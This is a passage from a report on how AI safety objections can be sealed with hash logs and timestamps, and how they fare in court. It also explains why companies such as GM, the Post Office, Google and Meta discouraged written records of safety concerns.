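- 3 × 41 + 49 = 172, which leaves 72.
- 3 × 66 + 72 = 270, which leaves 70.

The answer matches the root, and the person checking has not seen any of the other seven records. If someone had changed the objection so that its fingerprint became 55, the last line would give 73.

Because this fingerprint has only two digits, a forger could soon find a different text that also produces 54. A SHA-256 fingerprint has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so finding a match is not feasible in practice.

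Each time the number of records doubles, the proof needs one more hash. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of a million records needs at most 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is at most 640 bytes.

The tree can also show that the operator has only added records. When the log had four entries, its root was 66. Someone who wrote that number down can check that those four records have not changed. They need only the 72 to calculate 3 × 66 + 72 = 270, whose last two digits match the current root, 70. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines both kinds of proof for real logs. For a million records, the second kind takes at most 21 hashes.

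### Sealing Patel's objection

The triage company and the developer could seal the objection as follows, using a log that an outsider such as an audit firm runs:

1. On 3 March Patel puts the objection, the full test report, the model version and some random data into one file.
2. Patel's computer calculates the file's hash and signs it.
3. It gets a token from a timestamp authority and registers the signed hash in the outside log. The log's operator sends back a signed *receipt* with the proof that the entry is in the tree.
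4. On 6 March Lin sends the file, signature, token and receipt to the developer. Novak, its safety lead, recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.
5. Novak signs a reply that contains the hash: "I received the file with this hash at 9:40 on 6 March. This confirms receipt, not agreement."
6. Lin registers Novak's reply as a second entry.

Novak's reply shows that the message arrived, as an ordinary acknowledgement would, and also which text it contained, because the hash matches only that text. Patel registers the objection three days before Novak sees it, so the developer can't keep it out of the log by failing to reply.

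The receipt could also help if the triage company dismissed Patel and cut off Patel's access to its files. Patel could keep the receipt at home without taking any confidential text. If a court later ordered the company to produce the objection, Patel could use the receipt to check that it was the original. But if the company had deleted the file, the receipt would show only that Patel had registered something on 3 March.

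### Fixing the date without revealing the text

The developer may not want the public to know how often its model misses emergencies, but the log won't reveal this because it contains only hashes. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues recommend the same approach in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* for statements too large or too sensitive to send to an outside service.

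A bare hash can still reveal a short text, because outsiders can guess the text and check whether the hashes match. Suppose Patel had sealed only the sentence "The model misses 4% of emergencies." A competitor could hash that sentence with every figure from 0.1% to 10.0%, which is only 100 guesses. Trying those figures in thousands of different wordings would take a laptop only a second or so.

This is why Patel adds random data before hashing. Sixteen random bytes have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Identical files have identical hashes, so the random data also keeps an observer from telling that two people sealed the same document. Patel must keep the random data with the text, because nobody can reproduce the hash without it.

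Secrecy also makes cheating possible. Patel could seal both an objection to the launch and an approval of it in separate files, wait to see what happens, and produce only the one that looks wise. Timestamps alone make this easy because the tokens don't name the person who requested them. A log with signed entries makes it harder because anyone can see that Patel registered two files on 3 March and ask for the other one.

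### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

The best-known logs of this kind protect websites. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a company called a certification authority. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and issued themselves hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Google engineers then developed *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that lets anyone see which certificates exist. Laurie and colleagues describe an experimental successor, but most logs in use follow the older design.

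Certificate logs let website owners spot certificates issued in their names that they never requested, although the logs can't stop an authority from issuing a false one. Chrome and Safari refuse certificates that come without proof of logging, so an authority that doesn't use the logs soon loses its customers. Nothing similar forces companies to log safety objections, since an AI product works just as well when an objection to it goes unrecorded.

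A hospital could refuse to switch on a company's triage model until the company shows a receipt for every objection, or a signed statement that there are none.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea to other goods in its architecture for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), which Birkholz and colleagues describe. A company signs a statement about a product, such as a test result or an approval, and sends it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published registration rules, then adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service, even if the service has closed. Several companies can register statements about the same product, including contradictory ones. The log could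 therefore hold both Patel's 4% and the developer's 0.8% for the same model version.

The SCITT architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, only in June 2026, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. In late November, a companion document on how software should communicate with a transparency service was still awaiting publication.

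About half of the 39 related drafts on the IETF list concern AI, mostly records of what AI agents have done. One, from October, would register an AI system's refusals of requests. Another, from September, covers evaluation criteria fixed before a test. The triage company could use it to register how it will measure the risk. But these are proposals by individuals. Anyone can post one, and the IETF has not endorsed them.

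AI developers have made more progress with signing the models themselves. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that signs models and can record the signature in a public log run by Sigstore, a free signing service. A deployer can then check that the model it downloaded is the one the developer released. This check doesn't help a company that uses the model over the internet, because it never has the file. No major AI company appears to register safety objections or risk acceptances in an outside log.

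### Objections that never reach the log

If Patel misread the test and the model actually misses 1%, the log will preserve the mistake. Birkholz and colleagues state that registration only proves who produced a statement. Patel can register a correction, but the log rightly keeps the first version.

They also warn that companies can register some statements and hold back others. This is the more serious weakness for safety records. A log with 200 favourable test results and no objections looks impressive, and all its proofs will be valid, even if a manager talked five testers out of objecting.

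Numbered entries are a partial remedy if the testing software assigns each number when a test starts, before anyone knows the result. A missing report then leaves a visible gap. Under such a system, Halliburton's deleted cement simulations would have left two numbered runs with no results. Investigators would have known to ask about them, even without knowing what the simulations showed.

Numbering the records can't reveal an objection that someone considered but never recorded. To address this, the company could require that, before each launch, everyone entitled to object register either an objection or a signed statement that they have none. Because everyone would register something, an outsider reading the hashes couldn't tell who objected. If only objectors registered, a lone entry from a tester a week before launch would strongly suggest an objection.

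Someone who is afraid to object will probably sign "no objections" on these returns, and that signature is worse evidence than silence because it is false. The form should therefore offer a third answer, "I have not reviewed this", which a frightened or busy person can give honestly. If half the testers choose it, Osei should find out why.

A dishonest log operator could also show the developer a tree that contains Patel's objection and the hospital a tree with something else in its place. In the toy example, the developer would see a root of 70 and the hospital perhaps 73, and each would receive valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues concede that their checks alone cannot catch this, so users have to trust the operator.

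The remedy is for outsiders to compare roots. If the hospital, an insurer and both companies save each day's root and exchange them once a week, they will notice any difference within days. The roots take up about 12 kilobytes a year. Comparing them is dull and nearly always finds nothing, so a program should do it and alert a named person if two roots differ.

### Getting the record into court

American courts ask whether a record is authentic and whether it is *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. Sealing a record helps a great deal in showing that it is authentic, but very little in answering a hearsay objection.

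Proving that a record was authentic used to require a witness. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives an example from Chelsea Manning's 2013 court-martial. Prosecutors wanted to use an archived copy of a WikiLeaks page, but the judge would admit it only if someone from the archive in San Francisco came to Maryland to vouch for it.

Two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, make most such trips unnecessary. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. An engineer who runs the log could certify in writing that it works properly and that the printout is accurate. According to Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, the engineer doesn't also have to show that the printout was a regular business record. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, such as a copy of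 Patel's file. A technician can certify that the copy's hash matches the original's. Under both rules, the party offering the evidence must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the material before trial.

These certificates don't make the contents admissible. In *United States v. Browne*, a federal appeals court held that Facebook's business records could show which accounts had exchanged messages and when, but that the messages themselves were not business records because Facebook did not rely on their truth. Prosecutors also needed other evidence that the defendant had used the "Billy Button" account. Patel's signature would make authorship easier to prove, although the other side could still claim that someone else had used the key.

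Whether the objection is hearsay depends on what it is offered to prove. If a patient's family offers it to show that the developer received a warning, it is generally not hearsay, because a warning gives notice even if the 4% figure is wrong. If the triage company offers it against the developer to prove that the model missed 4%, it is hearsay and needs an exception to be admitted.

The hearsay exception most likely to apply is Rule 803(6), for business records. According to *§ 33.10 Business Records*, someone with firsthand knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The organisation must make and keep such records as a regular practice, and nothing about the source or circumstances should suggest that the record is untrustworthy. The rule covers opinions as well as facts.

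A company that has every tester register results and objections on the same day would have a good argument that the entries are business records. A memo that Patel wrote for the lawsuit would be harder to defend as one. In CounselStack's *United States v. Joe Edd Williams*, a 1981 case, an appeals court refused to treat a statement as a business record because its author had made it almost three years after the event, solely for the trial. A timestamp would not have helped, because the statement was made too late.

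Under Rule 803(7), which Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence* reproduces, a gap in a regularly kept record can also be evidence that something did not happen. A triage company with a complete register of objections could use it to argue that nobody objected to a launch. The family could answer that the register was untrustworthy, perhaps because Lin decided which objections to enter. Testers therefore need to be able to enter their objections themselves.

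Under the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, a court may not reject an electronic signature or timestamp merely because it is electronic. If the timestamp comes from a *qualified* provider, one that a national authority has approved and supervises, the court must presume that the date is accurate and the data unaltered unless the other side proves otherwise.

Qualified registered delivery, the electronic equivalent of registered post, goes further. The court presumes that the identified sender sent the message, that the identified recipient received it, and that the dates are right. These presumptions cover nearly everything Lin needs to prove about the notice to the developer. Amendments in 2024 added qualified electronic ledgers, whose entries the court presumes are intact and in the right order. None of these presumptions covers whether Patel's 4% is correct.

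### Signatures that must last ten years

Digital signatures weaken as methods of attack improve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues those standards, remains confident in them and urged organisations to switch faster.

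If someone learns to forge the kind of signature Patel used, a signature dated 3 March will no longer prove that Patel made it. Adams and colleagues recommended in 2001 that users get a new timestamp for old tokens while the original signature can still be trusted. The triage company would do this by sending the authority a single hash of the file, both signatures and the old token. The new token, signed with a post-quantum method, would show that the old signatures existed before anyone could forge them.

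The National Security Agency has chosen ML-DSA-87 for signatures and SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing in sensitive US government systems (Stern, 2026). The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires post-quantum signatures on federal agencies' most important systems by the end of 2031. A record signed in 2026 and kept for ten years will outlast that deadline by five years, so a company choosing a sealing tool today should check that the tool can switch methods.

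Roots that outsiders have saved are less exposed to this problem. If the hospital wrote down the log's root on 3 March, its copy can still show that the entries covered by that root existed by that date, even after every signature has become forgeable, as long as the hash method remains secure.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Some much simpler methods do nearly as well.

| Method | Rough cost | Main weakness |
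|---|---|---|
| Email to the other company | Almost nothing | Each side can edit its own copy |
| Email to outside counsel | A few minutes, plus any fee | Counsel works for one side, and may have to withhold the message as privileged |
| Deposit with an escrow agent | Usually a yearly fee | The agent holds the full text and has to stay in business |
| Trusted timestamp | Free or very cheap | Proves only the date and the exact text, and somebody must keep the file |
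| Shared log | Weeks of an engineer's time, plus an outside operator | Needs monitors, and a rule that people must use it |

An ordinary email to the developer is useful evidence because both companies have a copy, so neither can change the text without risking exposure. Many mail servers also add a digital signature. If somebody has kept the matching public key, the signature can show years later that the message came from the sender's domain and hasn't changed.

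Few disputes between AI companies and their partners have involved suspected forgery. Nobody has accused Microsoft of altering a record of the India test, for example. Instead, the important records are missing, are private or were never written. Kilminster's fax before the *Challenger* launch was also genuine, but it was misleading, and hashing it would not have corrected that.

A shared log is therefore probably more than a company like the triage firm needs. If the log costs $50,000 in its first year and the company records 40 objections, that is $1,250 per objection, and the money would be better spent finding out whether nurses check patients at night. The company could instead email each objection to the developer and outside counsel and get a timestamp for the file, which would take a few minutes.

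If a large developer exchanges 20,000 safety notices a year with its customers, the same $50,000 comes to $2.50 per notice. Those customers also have more reason to want a log that the developer doesn't control, because the developer will often hold most of the other evidence.

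## Why companies avoid writing objections down

Staff won't use even a free and perfect log if they believe that writing an objection down can only hurt their employer. Some do believe this, and lawyers sometimes encourage them. A written warning can prove in court that a company knew about a danger, and in the United States that proof can multiply what it has to pay.

### How a warning becomes evidence

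Suppose the triage company launches with Patel's objection on file, the model misses an emergency, and the patient's family sues. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the family's lawyers would ask for every message about the model's miss rate and would get Patel's objection and Grant's signed risk acceptance.

To prove negligence, the family has to show that a careful company would have acted differently, which is much easier if the company's own tester told it to act differently. The objection also limits what witnesses can plausibly claim. If Osei testifies that nobody expected the model to miss emergencies, a lawyer can read out Patel's email.

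The objection could matter most for *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. In California, the family would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety, which is hard to show without proof that the company knew of the danger. The family must also tie the conduct to an officer, a director or a managing agent. The company may therefore pay less if the objection reaches Lin but not Grant, which gives executives a reason not to ask for bad news. English courts award punitive damages only in a few situations, so companies fear them mainly in the United States.

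A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to leave objections unwritten can be. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a death that leads to a successful lawsuit. The company would pay $5 million if the family can't prove that it knew of the danger, and $20 million if the family can. With nothing in writing, the expected cost is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. With an objection on file that nobody acts on, it is $400,000. Recording the objection would save the company money only if it led to changes that cut the risk of a death by more than three-quarters.

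But this assumes that silence keeps the company's knowledge secret, and Patel could testify. Suppose acting on the objection would halve the risk, so that the expected cost with the objection on file is 1% of $20 million, or $200,000. Silence then has the same expected cost if there is a one in three chance that the company's knowledge comes out anyway. The calculation also counts a patient's death only as a financial loss to the company.

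### The case for caution

Lawyers may urge caution because people write carelessly to colleagues, not because they want to hide anything. If a tester types "this thing is going to kill someone" after a bad afternoon of testing, a jury may read it as a considered prediction. The company would have to explain the message even if its author knew nothing about the test.

Hindsight adds to the legal risk of having a warning on record. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. They told a second group that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. Only 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent, although both groups had the same information about the risk. A jury may also see only the one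 warning that came true, out of hundreds the company received.

Lawyers and journalists can also quote a document selectively. The best-known example is a Ford memo that compared the cost of safer fuel systems with the value of the lives they would save, at $200,000 each. According to the law professor Gary Schwartz, Ford wrote the memo for regulators, about fuel leaks in rollovers across the whole American car fleet. Many people believe instead that Ford wrote it to decide whether to fix the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind. The jury in the most famous Pinto trial never saw the memo, but still awarded $125 million in punitive damages because other evidence suggested that Ford knew of the danger from crash tests. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

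A company may even have to pay more in court because it studied a risk. In a mock-trial study published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that jurors tended to punish a carmaker more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives at stake. Placing a higher value on each life did not make jurors more lenient. A lawyer who has read this research could reasonably worry about a form like Grant's.

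These are strong arguments for writing objections carefully and keeping the answer to each one next to it, but much weaker arguments for writing nothing. "The model missed 20 of 500 emergencies" is hard to quote misleadingly. If Osei also records that the hospital has put a nurse on triage at night, the family will find it harder to show that the company consciously disregarded the danger.

### General Motors and its forbidden words

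GM sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned off too easily. A heavy key ring could stall the car while it was moving and disable the airbags. GM engineers knew about the stalls by 2004, but GM did not start recalling the cars until 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) described employees who took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. No witness could name a lawyer who had given such an instruction, no lawyer admitted giving one, and the investigators found no document containing one. Employees had passed the belief on to one another for years. As a result, many meetings had no clear record of who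 attended or what they decided.

A 2008 GM training presentation listed 68 words to avoid, according to the Associated Press' *GM recall investigation reveals banned words*. GM warned employees that "defect" could count as a legal admission and told them to write "does not perform to design" instead. They were also to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter".

Some of GM's advice on wording was good. CNN's *"Deathtrap," "widowmaker," "rolling sarcophagus"* (2014) reports that GM discouraged comments such as "Unbelievable engineering screw-up" and preferred descriptions of what happened, such as that the windshield wipers ran for a few seconds and then quit for several minutes. An engineer can act on that description, and it would also be stronger evidence in court than the insult.

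But "defect" is also a legal term in American car safety law. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect has five working days to tell the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If engineers learn to avoid the word, they may also put off deciding whether they have found a defect. In a consent order, NHTSA (2014) fined GM $35 million for missing this deadline.

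GM staff habitually avoided words that might attract the attention of the regulator, NHTSA. In February 2005, GM told dealers that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident, that this could cause a "stall", and that customers should take unnecessary items off their key rings. GM did not send that notice to consumers. In December, it prepared a service bulletin for dealers and NHTSA. An early draft also used the word "stall", but GM removed it from the final version, according to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014).

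The clearest written warning was in the lawyers' own files. Valukas told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that outside lawyers had warned GM that it might owe punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem for so long. In a 2013 evaluation, outside counsel wrote that there was a compelling argument that GM had done essentially nothing for nine years. GM's senior lawyers did not pass this on to their own boss, the general counsel, who could have pressed for a recall. Privilege also helped keep the warning from the families who were suing. According to Vlasic, GM also checked employees' emails once a year for sensitive information that someone could use against the company.

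A missing engineering record probably did more damage than the missing notes. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without giving it a new part number. Investigators spent years wondering why newer Cobalts had fewer airbag failures when the switch seemed to be the same. In 2013 an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and saw the difference, but GM took another ten months to recall the cars.

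Fear of lawyers explains only part of the delay. The engineers who first studied the stalls did not realise that the airbags would fail too. They saw the stalls as an inconvenience for customers and argued about whether a repair was worth the money, so good minutes from 2005 would mostly have recorded a debate about cost. But later investigators could have learned from those minutes what the engineers had assumed, and someone who knew how the airbags worked could have corrected the mistake.

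At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing (*The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016), subcommittee chair Tim Murphy complained that the Valukas report did not reveal whether GM's lawyers had deliberately kept information out of earlier lawsuits. An article in ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, accepted some of the report's lessons but argued that others were based on a misunderstanding of what in-house counsel can do.

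### The Post Office's "shredding advice"

Nobody could trace the source of the instruction at GM to avoid taking notes, but a barrister wrote down a similar instruction at Britain's Post Office within days of hearing about it.

The Post Office used Horizon, accounting software from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, many of them for losses that may have existed only in the software.

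On 3 July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised on these prosecutions, told the Post Office to collect every known Horizon bug and complaint in one place. To do this, the Post Office set up a weekly conference call between its IT, legal and security teams and its outside lawyers, according to Post Office Scandal's *Martin Smith and the Instruction to Shred*. A colleague who went with Clarke to the meeting recalls, in a statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), that Clarke explained the duty to disclose evidence in criminal cases and wanted a central record.

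The arrangement lasted for three calls. On 2 August Clarke wrote a second advice, published as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Disclosure* (2013). He had heard that staff had typed and emailed the minutes of one call, and that someone had then ordered the emails and minutes to be "shredded". Handwritten notes were to go to the head of security untyped. Someone had also advised that an issue that was not minuted was "not in the public domain and therefore not disclosable".

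Clarke replied that this was wrong in criminal law. A prosecutor in England must record relevant information that exists only in someone's head, keep it, and disclose it if it might help the defence. This includes an investigator's knowledge of a Horizon bug, even if nobody has taken notes. Clarke added that deciding not to keep records in order to avoid disclosure might amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

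He left open "the position in civil law", where the bad advice would have been closer to the truth. A company being sued must usually hand over its existing relevant documents, but it has no general duty to write new ones. Lawyers can still question the people who were in the meeting, though they may struggle to identify them.

Clarke was reporting what others had told him. According to The Independent's *Post Office staff defended Horizon in ‘an almost religious panic’, inquiry told* (2024), he testified that the head of security, John Scott, had allegedly given the order, which Clarke called a "deliberate back-covering exercise". But his written advice is strong evidence that the Post Office's own lawyers knew of the allegation by 2 August. The advice came to light more than seven years later, during the subpostmasters' appeals. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions.

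### Google's disappearing chats

American companies must keep what they have already written once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information it should have kept, and the information is lost and cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order what is needed to repair the harm. The harshest penalties require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge can then tell the jury that it may or must presume the lost information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company.

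This rule was at issue in three antitrust cases because of Google's internal chat program. The program kept chats for at least 30 days if the history setting was on and deleted them after 24 hours if it was off. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, "off" was the default for many chats, including every conversation between two people. Google left it to employees under a litigation hold (an instruction to stop deleting relevant documents) to turn the history on for each relevant chat.

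In March 2023 Judge James Donato found, in a case brought by the game company Epic, that Google had fallen far short of its duty to keep employee chats. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* records Google's argument that it took reasonable steps and that the rule "does not call for perfection". Google saw no reason to think that the chats contained anything important that was missing from its emails and other documents. A spokesperson told Fox Business that Google had handed over more than three million documents, including thousands of chats (*Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*). Donato later allowed the jury to infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and in December 2023 the jury found for Epic.

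The other two judges criticized Google but did not sanction it. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He imposed no sanctions because he had enough evidence without the chats, but JD Supra's *Antitrust Sanctions* quotes his warning that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one". Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to impose sanctions "at this juncture" when she decided a case about Google's advertising technology on 17 April 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* explains that she thought Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but had already ruled mostly for the government on the available evidence.

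This is a weak deterrent. The judge may see no need for a penalty if the surviving evidence is enough for the other side to win, and if it isn't, the other side may struggle to show that the missing messages mattered. Google lost all three cases, but it is hard to know how much more the missing chats would have hurt it.

Rule 37(e) also doesn't cover conversations that nobody writes down. Mehta observed that Google had trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create bad evidence. An AI company risks sanctions if it deletes its testers' chats after learning of a death, but not if it has always told testers to phone instead of writing.

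### What privilege covers

A company can also write its objections down and try to keep them from the other side in a lawsuit. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. When the client is a company, this can include communications from ordinary employees who give its lawyers the facts they need. *Work product* is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. The other side can sometimes get factual work product if it has a substantial need and no reasonable alternative, but judges protect a lawyer's opinions much more strongly.

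| Communication in the triage example | Protected? |
|---|---|
| Patel asks the company's lawyer in confidence whether launching at 4% would breach the contract | Yes, very probably |
| Patel sends Lin the objection and copies in the lawyer | Probably not, because Patel wants Lin to delay the launch |
| Patel writes "privileged" at the top of the test report | No, the label changes nothing |
| After a death, the lawyer asks Patel for an account of the test to prepare for a lawsuit | Yes, very probably, as work product |
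| Lin forwards the lawyer's advice to the developer | Probably not any longer, unless the two companies share a legal interest |

Privilege protects communications but not the facts in them. Even if Patel told only the lawyer about the 20 missed emergencies, the family's lawyer could ask Patel under oath how many the model had missed.

Copying in a lawyer doesn't make an email privileged if the sender isn't asking for legal advice. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted that he had marked emails privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential", according to a plaintiffs' motion that Edelman summarizes in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. The motion also quotes Donato, who called Google's use of the label a "frankly astonishing abuse". Misusing the label can backfire, because a judge who finds that a company has marked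 ordinary business emails as privileged will look harder at its other privilege claims.

A company also can't rely on only the privileged material that helps it and withhold the rest. In the search case, Google cited its instructions to employees about preserving chats as evidence of its good faith, but did not want to hand over the full instructions. Sidley reports that Mehta ordered Google to produce them because it could not disclose "as much as it pleases" and keep the rest private.

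### Sharing a lawyer's advice with a partner

A company that shares privileged legal advice with another company usually waives the privilege, and the family's lawyers could then demand the advice from either company. An exception applies if the companies have a common legal interest and share the advice to pursue it. The triage company and the developer would have such an interest if the family sued them both and they planned a joint defence. A shared wish to launch on time would not qualify, because it is a commercial interest. New York's highest court ruled in 2016 that the exception applies only when the companies face a lawsuit or reasonably expect one.

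Work product is safer to share, because a company usually loses work-product protection only by giving the document to an opponent or making it much easier for an opponent to get. But the two companies could become opponents if each blames the other for a death.

The simplest solution is to keep the safety facts and the legal advice in separate documents. The notice to the developer needs only the facts, and the lawyer's view of who would be liable belongs in a memo that stays inside the triage company. Lin can then send the warning without waiting for a lawyer to decide which sentences are safe to share.

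### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

Privilege also doesn't protect a client who uses a lawyer's help to commit or hide a crime or fraud (the *crime-fraud exception*). The other side doesn't have to prove the crime or fraud, but it has to give the judge good reason to believe that the communications helped carry out or hide it.

Meta has faced this exception over its research on young users. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress internal documents about children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, said a manager had ordered the deletion of a recorded interview in which a German teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother.

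Meta replied that a few examples had been combined to create a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in the relevant division since 2022. It also pointed out that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That could be a legitimate reason to delete the interview, but it would not explain why nobody kept an anonymous note of what the teenager had described.

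The following month, Yvonne Williams, a trial judge in the District of Columbia, applied the crime-fraud exception to some communications by Meta's lawyers in the District's lawsuit against the company. She found that lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" or limit parts of their work on harm to teenagers to reduce Meta's liability. Meta called these routine discussions between lawyers and their client, and said that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling concerned which documents the District could see, not whether Meta had broken the law.

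A lawyer can properly tell a researcher that "causes depression" claims more than a survey can show. Removing an accurate result because it would be expensive in court is different. Companies could make it easier to distinguish these edits by keeping the researcher's original draft, the lawyer's changes and the reason for each change. This would be uncomfortable for the lawyers, but it would protect those who had only corrected an exaggeration.

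### The OpenAI review without a written report

The review of Sam Altman's dismissal raises a similar problem on a larger scale. In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI announced the following March that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews and "briefed the Special Committee several times". The firm produced no written report, so the committee apparently received the full findings orally.

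OpenAI did publish a summary of a few paragraphs. It attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, and says that his conduct "did not mandate removal". *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) notes that the summary does not explain what caused the loss of trust.

The board publicly defended the review as thorough. OpenAI said that the committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority it needed, and that the directors had unanimously concluded that Altman was the right leader. Neither point explains why nobody wrote the findings down. There are respectable reasons to report orally. Witnesses may speak more freely, and opponents can't obtain written findings if there are none. With litigation likely, many American lawyers would have advised an oral report.

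Without a written report, outsiders cannot check an investigation's conclusions. WilmerHale found that the previous board had not acted out of "concerns regarding product safety or security". But Helen Toner had found that OpenAI's documents did not support what Altman had told the directors about safety approvals. WilmerHale may still be right, since a director can be more troubled by a false statement than by the risk it concerned. A written report would show whether WilmerHale looked at the approvals and how it reached its conclusion.

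GM, by contrast, published Valukas's report, even though every page carried a privilege notice. People suing GM then demanded the notes from the interviews behind it, but the court refused to order their release, as Thompson Hine's *Privilege covers lawyer notes from GM ignition switch investigation, district court finds* reports. Other courts may be less protective, but the ruling suggests that a company can publish detailed findings without giving up its lawyers' notes. OpenAI could have published a longer account with witnesses' names removed.

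### What Delaware courts infer from silence

An empty record can directly hurt directors in Delaware, where many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated. Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks that matter most to the business. Before suing, shareholders can ask to inspect some of the company's records, including board minutes. If those records show no discussion of a major risk, shareholders may use that as evidence that the directors failed to monitor it.

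*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety and no committee responsible for it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that it could fairly infer that the directors had made no effort to monitor food safety, and let the shareholders' case continue. The defendants settled for $60 million.

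In 2021 a lower Delaware court reasoned in the same way about Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people. Boeing had given the shareholders its board's records before they sued, and it had every reason to include documents that would help its directors. The judge, Morgan Zurn, therefore inferred that if the records contained no sign of a board discussion of safety, it probably had not taken place. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

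Both courts ruled at an early stage, when a judge must read the facts in the shareholders' favour, so neither found that the directors had actually neglected safety. The money went to the companies, not to the victims or their families. But the rulings change a lawyer's advice, because a director who discussed a danger but has no minutes recording the discussion may end up in the same position as one who never discussed it.

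In March 2025 Delaware narrowed its law on shareholders' inspection of company records. Shareholders can now usually get only a fixed list of formal records, such as minutes, materials given to directors and certain financial statements, and generally can't get emails. But if a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce whatever serves the same purpose. A board that keeps full minutes therefore has a better chance of keeping its emails private, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to favour good minutes.

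Patel's objection might never reach the triage company's board, and a Delaware court would not necessarily blame the directors for not knowing about it. The directors would be in a much stronger position if their minutes showed that they regularly asked how many emergencies the model was missing and what the testers thought of the model.

### Does fear of discovery reduce documentation?

Legal concerns clearly discourage written records in some cases. GM's employees told investigators that they avoided taking notes because of what they thought the lawyers wanted, and the Post Office's staff heard that problems left out of the minutes would stay secret. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, or how many safety warnings go unwritten because of it. Viscusi's mock trials suggest that companies have reason to worry, but they don't show how engineers respond.

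This is hard to measure because researchers can't count documents that don't exist. An anonymous staff survey would give a rough count of the objections that people raised only aloud, and could also show why so few people file formal dissents. A better test would compare similar teams before and after a change in the law, such as a new reporting scheme that keeps safety reports out of court.

Changes in liability law might also weaken the fear. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports growing support for holding AI companies responsible for harm they cause even if they weren't careless, as many places already do with the owners of tigers. Under that rule, the patient's family would not need Patel's email to win compensation, so the company would gain less by discouraging Patel from writing it. The email could still lead to punitive damages, because those would depend on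 what the company knew. Lawmakers who want testers to write freely would also have to decide what a jury may do with a warning that the company received, considered and wrongly rejected.

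## Legal protection for candid safety records

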